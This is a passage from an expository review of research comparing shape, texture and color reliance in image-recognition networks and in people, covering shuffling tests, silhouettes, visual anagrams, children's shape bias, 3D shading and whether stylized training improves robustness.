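The bilateral filter preserves shape better than the blur, which is why Burgert and colleagues preferred it, but it leaves about half of the texture. Shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape, so by these measures the shape test is much harsher than the texture test. The texture measures are also capped at 100%, so they can't capture the sharp new edges where shuffled tiles meet.

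### How much accuracy remains

The test set had 50 photographs in each of 16 everyday categories. Most were those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, in only one of its versions. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without color |
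|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | nearly 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| DeiT | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP, with a ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost 72% of its accuracy when the researchers shuffled small tiles but only 20% when they filtered out texture. People also lost the most accuracy when small tiles were shuffled, but far less than this network did. CLIP came closest to people in every column except color, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. The ViT did about as well as the ResNet-50 with modern training, which is some evidence against the idea that transformers inherently use shape more than CNNs do. But the transformers DeiT and Swin kept more of their accuracy without local shape than any CNN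 in the study did.

Part of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%, so a network that ranked "dog" first with 45% for a picture of a dog was marked wrong. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the top-ranked category instead, the share that the basic ResNet-50 kept without local shape rose from 28% to 36%. For ConvNeXtV2, a modern CNN, it rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with people. The order of the cues stayed the same for both networks.

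### Is it really local shape?

The best argument for Burgert and colleagues' conclusion is that shuffling leaves fur, feathers and brickwork almost intact within each tile. If the basic ResNet-50 could recognize a dog from its fur alone, it should have stayed accurate on tiles 37 pixels wide. It didn't, so it evidently relied on features larger than that. It mostly didn't need the arrangement of the whole picture, since it kept 83% of its accuracy with tiles twice as wide.

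But "local shape" is an odd name for what the small tiles lack, since a tile 37 pixels wide can still contain an eye or a beak. BagNet-33 does well on ImageNet using only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, so patches of this size contain plenty of information for a network that has learned to use them. Either the ResNet-50 had learned to depend on larger pieces, or something else about the shuffled pictures lowered its accuracy.

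The seams between tiles could explain some of the accuracy lost on shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues tested this by taking the thin strips along the seams of a shuffled picture and laying them over the intact one. This adds visible grid lines but leaves every part of the object in its place. The table shows what percentage of their accuracy three CNNs kept.

| | Grid lines only, 4 by 4 | Shuffled, 4 by 4 | Grid lines only, 8 by 8 | Shuffled, 8 by 8 |
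|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 81 | 55 | 54 | 7 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 84 | 55 | 34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96 | 86 | 91 | 35 |

Shuffling always reduced accuracy more than the lines alone, so the seams can't explain the whole effect, though they could explain much of it. On the 8 by 8 grid, the loss from the lines alone was about half the loss from shuffling for the basic ResNet-50, and about two-thirds for the ResNet-50 with modern training. As Burgert and colleagues point out, the lines also interrupt contours, so some of the loss they cause may come from disrupted shape.

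An earlier experiment also suggests that seams matter. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs by texture synthesis, which leaves no seams, VGG-16 kept almost 90% of its top-five accuracy. But that method matches the statistics of a very similar network's activations, so it probably preserves exactly what VGG-16 uses.

Training can accustom a network to the abrupt borders that shuffling creates. CutMix, a common augmentation, creates the same kind of border by pasting a rectangle from one training picture into another. Eight of the twelve networks were trained with CutMix, according to the settings that Burgert and colleagues list. Those eight kept between 44% and 76% of their accuracy on the small tiles, while the other four kept between 22% and 42%. The two groups differ in many other ways, so CutMix may not be the cause. Still, modern training may have taught networks to tolerate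 cut-up pictures rather than to depend less on local shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that augmentations similar to their transformations could affect the results.

The definition of texture matters too. A zebra's stripes are usually considered a texture because they repeat across the coat. But wide, high-contrast stripes would largely survive a filter that smooths fine detail, while cutting the image into tiles and shuffling them would break the stripes up. A network that depended on such stripes could therefore lose more from shuffling than from filtering and appear to rely on local shape. The two sides of the dispute can describe the same behavior differently when patterns are this coarse, as they can with the repeated chair legs in some conflict pictures.

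The definition of texture doesn't fully explain the results. Burgert and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues would both call fine fur a texture, yet the basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after the filter weakened such detail. How much it would keep with no fine texture at all is unknown, because the filter left half of the measured texture. The changes used to remove each cue differ in strength, which is probably one reason why Jiang and colleagues found the reverse order after adjusting for the damage each change does.

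The choice of pictures also made texture look less important. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Texture therefore mattered more for separating narrow classes than for choosing among 16 broad ones, although the 16-category pictures were also unusually easy. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Exceptions that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, guacamole, stone walls and zebras, which all have distinctive surfaces that fit inside a small tile.

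### Medical and satellite images

Suppression needs no special pictures, so researchers can apply it where a cue-conflict image would make no sense. Nobody can put the texture of a blood cell on the shape of a rash and ask which class it belongs to. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections each of photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. The collections had different numbers of classes, so they corrected for guessing:

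$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

If accuracy on a ten-class collection fell from 90% to 50%, for example, relative accuracy would be (50 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 50%.

On photographs, the networks' performance fell most when shuffling disrupted shape, and fell little with filtering or grayscale conversion. Grayscale conversion caused a large drop on most of the medical collections; the exception was a set of chest X-rays, which had no color to begin with. The drop makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue, whose color can be a sign of disease. Results also varied more among the medical collections. Filtering hurt recognition of tissue samples and blood cells but made little difference for retinas and skin.

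The satellite and aerial networks relied on texture more than the other networks did, and they also used color. Many of their classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are repeated patterns with no characteristic outline. Disrupting shape reduced the performance of the satellite and aerial networks less than that of the photograph networks.

Some of the difference comes from the networks' starting weights. Most of the photograph networks started from ImageNet weights, whereas the medical and satellite networks started from random ones. Photograph networks that started from random weights were more sensitive to the loss of texture and color. Satellite networks that started from ImageNet weights were less sensitive to it and relied slightly more on shape. Still, the broad pattern in each field remained when the starting weights changed, and most results were similar when Burgert and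 colleagues used other transformations for the same cues. An ordinary ResNet-50 can evidently learn to depend mainly on any of the three cues, given classes that require it.

### Silhouettes with rearranged parts

The shuffling test is weak evidence of whether a network can use global shape. People kept 97% of their accuracy with the 3 by 3 grid, because a single large tile is often enough to identify the object. Testing whether an observer uses the arrangement of parts requires pictures that can't be identified from their parts alone.

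Silhouettes come closer, since they have no texture and only one contour. In the 2018 study by Baker and colleagues, the right label was among VGG-19's top five for 20 of 40 black silhouettes and among AlexNet's for 15. VGG-19's success on half the pictures shows that it used the contour in some way. But its top label for a porcupine was "bald eagle", and AlexNet's for a lion was "goose". For a bear outlined mostly in straight lines, VGG-19's guesses included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which have straight edges but look nothing like a bear overall.

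The color of the silhouettes also affected recognition, although a uniform color contains no useful information about these objects. VGG-19 recognized only nine of the silhouettes when they were red and seven when they were white on black. It labeled a red cannon a "fire engine". When Baker and colleagues tested VGG-19 on 40 outline drawings, the correct label was among its top five for only two drawings, while "envelope" was among the top five for 19.

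These errors suggested that the networks used short stretches of contour but not the overall form. Baker and colleagues tested this with six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognized: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version, they rearranged the parts of each object. VGG-19 still ranked the right label in its top five for five of the six, and for the shirt it gave "sweatshirt". Ten students who saw the same pictures for one second named 28% of them.

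In the other version, the parts stayed in place but the contour had small saw teeth. VGG-19 got none of the six right, and the correct label ranked 96th on average. Another ten students named 92% correctly. VGG-19's guesses often included poodles and other curly-haired dogs, so it may have treated the jagged contour as fur. If so, the saw teeth added something like a texture as well as removing local shape.

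Six pictures are too few to support Baker and colleagues' conclusion that these networks have no access to global shape. VGG-19 also gave the correct label about twice the probability when the parts were in their proper places, so the arrangement made some difference, although rearranging the parts would also have changed some local contours. The experiment does show that a network can recognize a silhouette without its overall form, and that people usually can't.

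In 2022, Baker and Elder cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the bottom half from left to right and rejoined the halves. The resulting pictures, which they called Frankensteins, keep nearly all of the local contour but have the legs the wrong way round. *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (Baker, 2022) lists them alongside whole and fragmented silhouettes. If an observer uses configuration, the spatial relations among the parts, a Frankenstein should be harder to recognize than a whole animal. York University's *Study even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) reports the conclusion that deep CNNs do not perceive configuration as people do.

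Doshi and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration.

*Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* compares how people and three networks, a ResNet-50 and two transformers, classified animal silhouettes. It describes an outline as a sum of waves, with low frequencies giving the broad bends and high frequencies the small bumps. It reports that people are much more sensitive than networks to the low frequencies. This fits the idea that networks depend more on local contour, and the test doesn't require scrambling the animals.

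### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues wanted pictures whose objects could not be identified from local evidence. They made each pair of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures have the same colors and the same patterns within the pieces, so a network has to use the arrangement to tell them apart.

An image generator made the pieces by gradually removing noise from a random picture. At every step, it predicted which noise to remove to produce a wolf. The researchers then rearranged the pieces, had the generator predict which noise to remove to produce an elephant, moved that prediction back into the original order and added the two:

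$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{wolf}} + \Pi^{-1}(\epsilon_{\text{elephant}})$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise and $\Pi^{-1}$ undoes the rearrangement. After many steps, the same pieces form either animal, depending on how they are arranged. The prompts asked for a painting in simple black paint on a gray background, so that color and surface would not indicate which animal was shown.

The test has 72 pairs drawn from nine animal categories. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly. Random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement would score zero, because it would give both pictures the same answer. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise just because a network gets worse at recognizing texture.

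The table shows scores, in percent, for some of the 86 networks. DINOv2 is a ViT trained without labels, and SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from captioned pictures.

| | Configural shape score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 5.5 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7 | – |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6 | 76.4 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1 | 84.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8 | 75.0 |

The two ViT-B/16 networks have the same basic architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but one recognizes more than three times as many pairs as the other. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet with or without much ability to use configuration. Doshi and colleagues also tested people, showing them each picture for 750 milliseconds, and the best networks came close to the human score. So the claim that networks have no access to global shape is out of date for the best transformers, even if it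 was roughly right for VGG-19.

Shape bias correlated only moderately with the configural score, at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

Networks might classify the pictures using the new patterns that appear where two pieces meet. BagNets can detect patterns that span a joint, but they scored only 1.4% to 5.5%, or one to four pairs. That makes this shortcut unlikely, though BagNets are also weaker classifiers in general. The black paint is unusual too, but Doshi and colleagues found that networks with low scores could still classify single anagram pictures and failed mainly at getting both members of a pair right. A larger set of 1,440 pairs gave almost the same ranking of networks, with a correlation of 0.99.

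Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores to the training objective. In DINOv2's training, one network receives a small crop of a picture and learns to match another network's output for a larger crop. This rewards relating a part to the whole. Captions may work similarly, because a caption describes the whole scene even when a crop shows only some of it. The explanation is plausible, but the networks also learned from different pictures, and their answers were obtained in different ways. SigLIP compared each picture with text, for example, while DINOv2 used a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels.

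### How a transformer keeps track of the arrangement

In a ViT, patches can exchange information only through attention, so researchers can test the effect of blocking part of that exchange. Doshi and colleagues did this to DINOv2, one group of layers at a time. When they let each patch attend only to neighbors within one or two steps, the configural score fell sharply, especially in the middle of the network. When they blocked those neighbors and left the distant patches, the score hardly changed. The same treatment had less effect on the ViT trained on labels.

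The two conditions remove very different numbers of patches. DINOv2 divides a picture into 256 patches, and each patch has at most 12 others within two steps. Restricting attention to these neighbors removes about 95% of the patches, whereas blocking them removes about 5%. The larger effect could partly reflect how much attention the researchers removed, not just how far it reached. This doesn't explain why the middle blocks mattered most, since the restriction was the same in every block.

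Another comparison measured how similar the activations for different pictures were at each layer. In an early layer of EVA-CLIP, another ViT trained with captions, two pictures made from the same pieces had similar activations even if they showed different animals. By the last layers, sharing pieces no longer made any difference, and pictures of the same animal had the most similar activations. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar activations in every layer.

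A follow-up by the same group looked at what DINOv2 does differently in those middle layers. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits the activations $f$ of the patch at position $p$ in picture $x$ into three parts:

$$f^{(p)}(x) = \mu_1 + \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} + \mu_{\text{content}}^{(p)}(x)$$

The first part is the activation's average over all pictures and positions. The second is its average at one position minus that overall average, and the third is the remainder for a particular picture. If an activation averages 5 overall and 7 in the top left corner, and a photograph produces 10 there, the three parts are 5, 2 and 3.

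The researchers applied this to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. In DINOv2, the position parts kept the layout of a flat map at every depth, with neighboring patches next to each other. In a ViT trained on labels, the map had collapsed almost to a line by the fifth of 12 layers. The content parts changed steadily from layer to layer in DINOv2 but stayed much the same in the label-trained ViT. The researchers suggest that DINOv2 turns a representation of "an eye" into one of "an eye in a face", while the label-trained ViT only sharpens its representation of the eye.

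*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) combines these findings into one account, in which a network perceives the whole if it keeps a precise record of where things are and if distant parts of the picture change how it represents each piece. The attention experiment directly supports the second condition. The evidence from the position maps is weaker, because it compares only two networks, which differ in training data as well as objective, and nobody tested whether flattening DINOv2's map would lower its score.

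The best support for the first half comes from changing how a network encodes position. A standard ViT starts by adding a fixed code for each location to its patches. Doshi and colleagues also tested versions of the label-trained ViT-B/16 that encode the positions of patches relative to one another. These versions scored between 38.9% and 52.8%, compared with 23.6% for the standard one. Training on labels therefore doesn't prevent a ViT from using configuration, although even the best of these versions scored well below SigLIP's 77.8%.

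## How does human shape bias compare?

Adults had a shape bias of 95.9% in the stylized test, but psychologists had long used the term "shape bias" for young children's tendency to apply a new word to objects of the same shape. The tasks differ because an adult who sees a cat with elephant skin already knows both animals and only has to name the object, while a child who hears a new word for an unfamiliar object has to guess what else the word applies to. A network could resemble people in one task and not the other.

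### Children learning new words

The standard version of the children's task comes from *The importance of shape in early lexical learning* by Landau, Smith and Jones (1988). They showed two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults an unfamiliar object, gave it a made-up name and asked which other objects had the same name. The other objects differed from the first in shape, size or texture. All three age groups gave shape more weight than size or texture. This preference was somewhat stronger at three than at two, and much stronger in adults.

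Landau and colleagues also asked which objects went together without naming any of them. Young children's preference for shape was much weaker in this version, so shape was not simply the property they noticed most. The preference also applies mainly to solid objects. Children tend to extend the name of a nonsolid substance to other things made of the same material.

A plausible explanation is that children learn from their first nouns that shape matters. Cups come in many colors and materials but have similar shapes, and a child who knows enough words like "cup" may expect the next noun to name things of similar shape too. Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith (2004) followed eight children from a median age of 17 months, when each child used fewer than 25 nouns, and tested them every three weeks. According to the summary in Nursery World's *Shape and the first hundred nouns*, the children paid more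 attention to shape in the word task as they learned more nouns, and began learning new nouns faster outside the task.

The correlation comes from only eight children, and causation could run in either direction, since attention to shape might help a child learn nouns. But Malhotra and colleagues mention longitudinal studies in which teaching very young children new categories intensively created a shape bias, which supports the idea that learning names strengthens this bias.

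### Giving networks the children's task

Ritter and colleagues adapted this research for their test with the tuning forks and the guitar capo, in which networks preferred shape to color. The strength of this preference fluctuated even during a single network's training, while the network's accuracy at classifying photographs changed little. Ritter and colleagues nevertheless proposed their networks as a model of how people learn words.

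Those networks had trained on ImageNet photographs, and Feinman and Lake thought it unclear whether such networks could acquire a shape bias from more suitable training sets. In their own small networks, the appearance of a shape bias predicted when word learning would speed up, much as in children. They trained these networks on labels that followed shape, so the experiment shows that learning names can produce a shape bias in a network, but not that children acquire theirs the same way.

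Neither study set shape against the texture of photographed objects. Tartaglini and colleagues did, and found that networks preferred shape once the texture no longer covered the background. Their closest match to the children's task used invented objects, which they made by filling 16 simple shapes with 16 photographed textures. Each of the 256 objects served in turn as the one the child would hear named. It had 15 possible shape matches and 15 possible texture matches, which gave 57,600 trials. In each trial, the network's choice was the match whose activations $b$ were more similar to the first object's activations $a$:

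$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

The networks generally chose shape less often for these objects than for familiar ones on white backgrounds. Most also chose shape less often as the objects got larger, and a few chose texture more often than shape at the largest sizes, perhaps because a larger object shows more of its texture.

When the objects appeared in random positions, an untrained ResNet-50 chose shape about half the time, as expected from guessing. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, a ViT and CLIP all chose shape more often than untrained networks of the same type. Children's preference for shape also grows with experience. Language can't fully explain the preference in networks, because a ResNet-50 trained without labels, using DINO, chose shape in nearly every trial with familiar objects on white backgrounds.

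### Why the two tests can disagree

A network can prefer shape to color and still prefer texture to shape, so Ritter and colleagues' result is compatible with that of the stylized test. Tartaglini and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with it, because their test also sets shape against texture.

Each shape match came from the same source picture as the image it was compared with, so the two outlines were identical. A network can therefore choose the shape match even if it can't group a sitting cat and a running cat into the same class. But to name the cat in a stylized picture, it has to connect that outline with a class it learned from many different outlines.

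The two tests also use different parts of the network. One compares activations within a layer, and the other uses the class scores from the final layer. Suppose a layer has four activations, the first two for shape and the last two for texture. The first object produces (2, 0, 1, 0), the shape match (2, 0, 0, 1) and the texture match (0, 2, 1, 0). The first object's cosine similarity is 0.8 with the shape match and 0.2 with the texture match, so the network chooses shape. But if the final layer gives the texture activations three times as much weight, the first object scores 3 for the texture's class and 2 for the shape's class, so the same network classifies it by texture.

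The pictures seem to have mattered more than the procedure, since fading the background had about the same effect on supervised networks under either procedure.

### People and networks learning the same new categories

Neither of these tasks shows which cue people learn when several predict the category. The closest counterpart to training networks on redundant cues is an experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, who taught people and a ResNet-50 the same five categories of invented objects. Shape and one other cue each always indicated the category.

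Each version had 25 participants. In each of 300 training trials, they saw an object for one second, guessed its category and learned whether they were right. After every 60 trials, they classified new objects without feedback. Some objects had only the shape or only the other cue, and some combined the shape of one category with the other cue from a different category.

The researchers compared both people and the network with an ideal learner that has no preference for any cue. It estimates how likely a cue is to have a value $k$ within a category by counting:

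$$P(k \mid \text{category}) = \frac{N_k + 1}{N + K}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples in the category, $N_k$ is the number of those with that value, and $K$ is the number of possible values. After 20 examples of a category, with five possible shapes and five possible colors, the learner gives the category's usual shape a probability of 21/25 and any other shape 1/25. The probabilities for color are the same. If a new object has the shape of one category and the color of another, the learner gives each of those two categories a probability of about 47%.

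People and the network both relied on the two cues less evenly than this. The ResNet-50 relied more on the non-shape cue in all four versions, whereas people relied on shape in three. In those three, people who saw only the non-shape cue were right 20% to 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People still relied on shape when it predicted the category in only 80% of the training trials, but the network came to depend almost entirely on the more predictive cue.

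The exception was the color of the whole object. Of the 25 people in that version, 12 relied mainly on shape and 13 on color. When shape became less reliable, the number relying on it fell to seven, but the groups were so small that this could be due to chance. Hardly anyone used both cues, so the average score made people look more like the ideal learner than any individual was.

The researchers then removed the informative shape and tested new groups of ten people on each of the other cues. The table shows how well people learned each cue by itself and what people relied on when shape was also available.

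| Cue | Relied on when shape was equally predictive | Accuracy without an informative shape (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Color of the whole object | Shape (12 people) or color (13) | 98.7 |
| Average size of the patches | Shape | 52.4 |
| Color of one segment | Shape | 21.5 |
| Location and color of one patch | Shape | 17.5 |

The network learned all four cues, but people could not learn the last two even when no other cue competed with them. In a further experiment, people still did no better than chance on those two cues after the researchers told them which cue to use, showed them examples, tripled the viewing time and offered more money. A pilot study had confirmed that people could see and locate a single patch, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the result.

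Malhotra and colleagues suspect that memory limited what people could learn. To learn which segment color goes with a category, a person may have to remember five colors and compare them with the colors of earlier objects. A CNN has no comparable difficulty, and can even learn to assign a million pictures of random noise to 1,000 arbitrary classes.

This makes the human preference for shape harder to interpret. In two of the versions, people may have relied on shape because it was the only cue they could learn. The version with whole-object color is a fairer test of preference, because people learned that color cue quickly and almost perfectly. In that version they split about evenly between color and shape, so 95.9% is a poor measure of how strongly people prefer shape when another cue is just as easy to use. People still differed from the network, since about half of them learned the shape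 cue in that version and the ResNet-50 learned no measurable shape cue.

The comparison was not entirely equal. The network trained on 2,000 pictures until it classified nearly all of them correctly, while people saw far fewer pictures but had spent their lives looking at objects. Pretraining on stylized pictures did not give the network a lasting preference for shape, but such pictures are a limited substitute for years of handling and naming things.

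### Silhouettes and crowded pictures

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a study in *iScience* comparing people to more than 200 networks. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur with no visible outline. Still others were filled with many small objects, which kept the details inside each object but destroyed the usual outline.

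None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and errors across all these conditions, and they consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette could identify the object. The study covered many architectures and training methods, so the deficit is unlikely to be specific to one kind of network.

Südostschweiz attributes the gap to the networks' focus on local details and textures. Tests with silhouettes alone can't establish that, because silhouettes also look nothing like the photographs most networks learn from. Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams avoid part of this problem by keeping the contours and shading inside the objects. The best networks came close to people on these images.

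### Shading and three-dimensional shape

A silhouette also removes the shading that shows how an object's surface curves. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, tested how much this matters. They took 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, including elephants, birds, mugs and phones, and rendered each from 12 directions in white on a black background. They then combined each of the 1,200 views with each of 100 textures by multiplying the two pictures pixel by pixel:

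$$I = g\,T$$

$T$ is the color of the texture and $g$ is the brightness of the rendered object, from 0 to 1. If $g$ is 0.4 where an elephant's ear casts a shadow on its neck, the texture there appears at 40% of its normal brightness. In a flat version of each picture, $g$ was 1 everywhere on the object, so only the outline showed its shape. Each version had 120,000 pictures.

The researchers tested a ViT, a Swin transformer and three ResNet-50s trained in different ways. They also tested 125 students, who named the shapes in one block of trials and the textures in another. The table shows the results as percentages, with averages for the five networks.

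| | Flat | Shaded |
|---|---|---|
| People, asked for the shape | 87 | 92 |
| People, asked for the texture | 56 | 58 |
| Networks, answers matching the shape | 35 | 46 |
| Networks, answers matching the texture | 27 | 19 |
| Networks, shape bias | 56 | 70 |

The students' scores measure how well they could name each cue when asked, not which one they would choose, so they don't give a human shape bias to compare with the networks'. However, the students named the shape of flat objects more often than the networks gave either the shape's or the texture's class.

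Among the networks, only Swin gave more texture answers than shape answers, and only for the flat pictures. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on flat pictures and 69% on shaded ones, compared with 22% in the original stylized test. The black background probably explains much of the difference, because the texture covered only the object. Stylized training had a large effect in the original test but raised the shape bias by only two or three points here.

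Cutler and colleagues also asked how shading helps. Observers might use it to work out the object's three-dimensional form, or it might make the picture look more like pictures they have seen before. Form should matter most for unusual views, such as an elephant from behind, where the outline reveals little about what the object is.

Shading raised people's accuracy on unusual views from 85% to 94% but left it at 95% on typical views. Networks gained more from shading on typical views (12 points) than on unusual ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues conclude that people infer three-dimensional structure from shading, while networks treat it as another surface pattern.

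That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because people had almost no room to improve with typical views, while the networks had plenty. The problem shows in a further experiment, in which the same researchers retrained the ViT to name the shapes, using typical, shaded views. They changed only its last layer and left alone the layers that extract information from the picture. Its accuracy rose sharply, and shading then helped it more with unusual views (from 77.9% to 92.4%) than with typical ones (from 85.6% to 97.8%), as it does with people.

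This experiment also shows that the ViT's activations already contained enough information to name most of the shapes. When the researchers retrained the whole network on typical, shaded views, it named 97.2% of the flat objects in unusual views, more than people did. These scores probably overstate how well the network recognizes shapes. The tests used the same 100 object models as the training, with just ten per category, so the network may have learned those particular objects.

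### Experience, task or architecture

Visual experience is the explanation with the most experimental support. Training that imitates infant vision raised a ResNet-50's shape bias to as much as 90% without changing its architecture. Experience with movement may matter too. People see objects from many sides as they walk around, whereas ImageNet consists of separate photographs. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) trained networks on sequences of views and information about the viewer's motion. These were the first networks to match human accuracy in their tests of three-dimensional perception. But the tests did not put shape and texture in conflict, and the networks were of a new type, so the training may not fully explain the result.

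People and ImageNet networks also learn to make different distinctions. Cutler and colleagues point out that their participants only had to tell apart broad categories such as birds and mugs, for which people rely mainly on shape. People use texture more when they distinguish similar kinds of things, as do experts when they read medical images. Some of the difference between people and networks could therefore arise because the people did a task that favors shape, while the networks also had to learn dog breeds.

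James Elder, who with Nicholas Baker tested networks on animal silhouettes with their halves misaligned, speculates that networks may also need training on a broader range of tasks than naming objects. The study did not test this idea. AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022) reports that changes to training and architecture meant to make the networks more like the brain had not made them sensitive to the arrangement of parts.

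Architecture seems to affect how closely networks match people, but ordinary CNNs can also learn at least one human skill that they usually lack. Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way humans* reports an experiment on networks for three-dimensional shapes. Removing a module that combines details into increasingly abstract descriptions made one network less like people, and adding the module to another made it more like them. Doshi (2025) found that CNNs trained to recognize objects did not join separate, aligned edges into longer contours as people do, but could learn to with further training.

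Cutler and colleagues found that the ViT relied on texture least and Swin most. The ViT's attention covers the whole picture, while Swin's is limited to a small window at a time, but the ViT had also trained on about 300 times as many pictures.

Human limitations may explain another part of the gap. Participants in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments ignored some cues because they couldn't learn them, even with help. If limited memory pushes people toward a few large, simple properties such as overall shape and color, a network without that limit could still learn different cues when trained on everything a child sees.

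## Does a stronger shape bias make a network more accurate or robust?

Geirhos and colleagues, who reported the texture preference, claimed in their paper's title that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". Robustness means staying accurate on pictures that differ from the training pictures, for example because of noise or bad weather. They reasoned that noise, rain and snow easily disturb an object's texture but leave its shape much the same. They also thought that reliance on shape could explain why people cope so well with distorted pictures. Later experiments suggest that training on stylized pictures helps, but mostly for reasons other than a stronger shape bias.

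### The evidence from stylized training

Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on stylized and ordinary photographs together, then on ordinary ones alone. It reached 76.72% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.13% for an ordinary ResNet-50. It was also a better starting point for object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and names it. The detection score rose from 70.7 to 75.1 on the Pascal VOC dataset and from 52.3 to 55.2 on the COCO dataset. Geirhos and colleagues found this unsurprising, since a correct box lines up with the object's outline.

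A network trained only on stylized pictures was less accurate than the ordinary network on clean photographs but did better on almost every distortion, including noise and low contrast, without having trained on any of them. The exception was blur. The researchers suspected that the network had come to rely on sharp edges, which are common in paintings.

The comparison looks different when each network's shape bias is listed beside its results. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) later tested the three stylized networks and an ordinary one on ImageNet-C, the collection of corrupted photographs. All figures except the detection scores are percentages.

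| Training pictures | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Pascal VOC detection | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 41.1 |
| Stylized | 81 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 39.8 |
| Both | 37 | 74.6 | 74.0 | 46.9 |
| Both, then ordinary | 23 | 76.7 | 75.1 | 43.6 |

The network with the best ImageNet accuracy and detection score had almost the same shape bias as the ordinary network, so shape bias can't explain its advantage. The network with by far the strongest shape bias was 16 points less accurate on ImageNet than the ordinary one and no better at detection.

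Whether that network counts as more robust than the ordinary one depends on the measure. It kept 66% of its ImageNet accuracy on corrupted photographs, compared with 54% for the ordinary network, but the ordinary network still classified slightly more of those photographs correctly.

### Separating stylization from shape bias

Stylized training raises shape bias, but it also shows the network the same kinds of objects in thousands of styles, and that variety might improve robustness by itself. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*

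They ran an edge detector on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes to turn each one into a black-and-white drawing of its contours. These edge maps contain shape but no texture or variety of style. For a second set, they repainted the edge maps in the styles of paintings. For a third, they blended each repainted edge map equally with the original photograph, which brought back some of the natural texture.

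Most of the ResNet-18s trained first on one kind of altered picture, then on that kind and ordinary photographs together. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in general ability can't explain the results. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape or by texture, and its accuracy on corrupted photographs.

| Altered training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted photographs (%) |
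|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6 |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but left the network slightly less robust than ordinary training did. Repainting the edge maps in various styles raised accuracy on corrupted photographs by almost ten points. Blending in the photographs raised it by another seven points, even though shape answers fell from 55 to 22. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from varied training pictures that still resemble photographs, and that shape bias is mostly a byproduct. Styles taken from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

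Mummadi and colleagues judged shape bias by the number of shape answers, and the usual ratio would rank the networks differently. By that ratio, the network trained on stylized photographs has a shape bias of 94% and the one trained on edge maps 75%. But the ratio doesn't predict robustness either. The edge-map network was less robust than the ordinary one, which has a ratio of 22%, and the most robust network had a ratio of 63%.

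The results also held for larger networks and more classes. With 200 classes, adding edge maps to stylized training increased shape answers from 273 to 337 out of 880, while accuracy on corrupted photographs fell from 52.4% to 47.7%.

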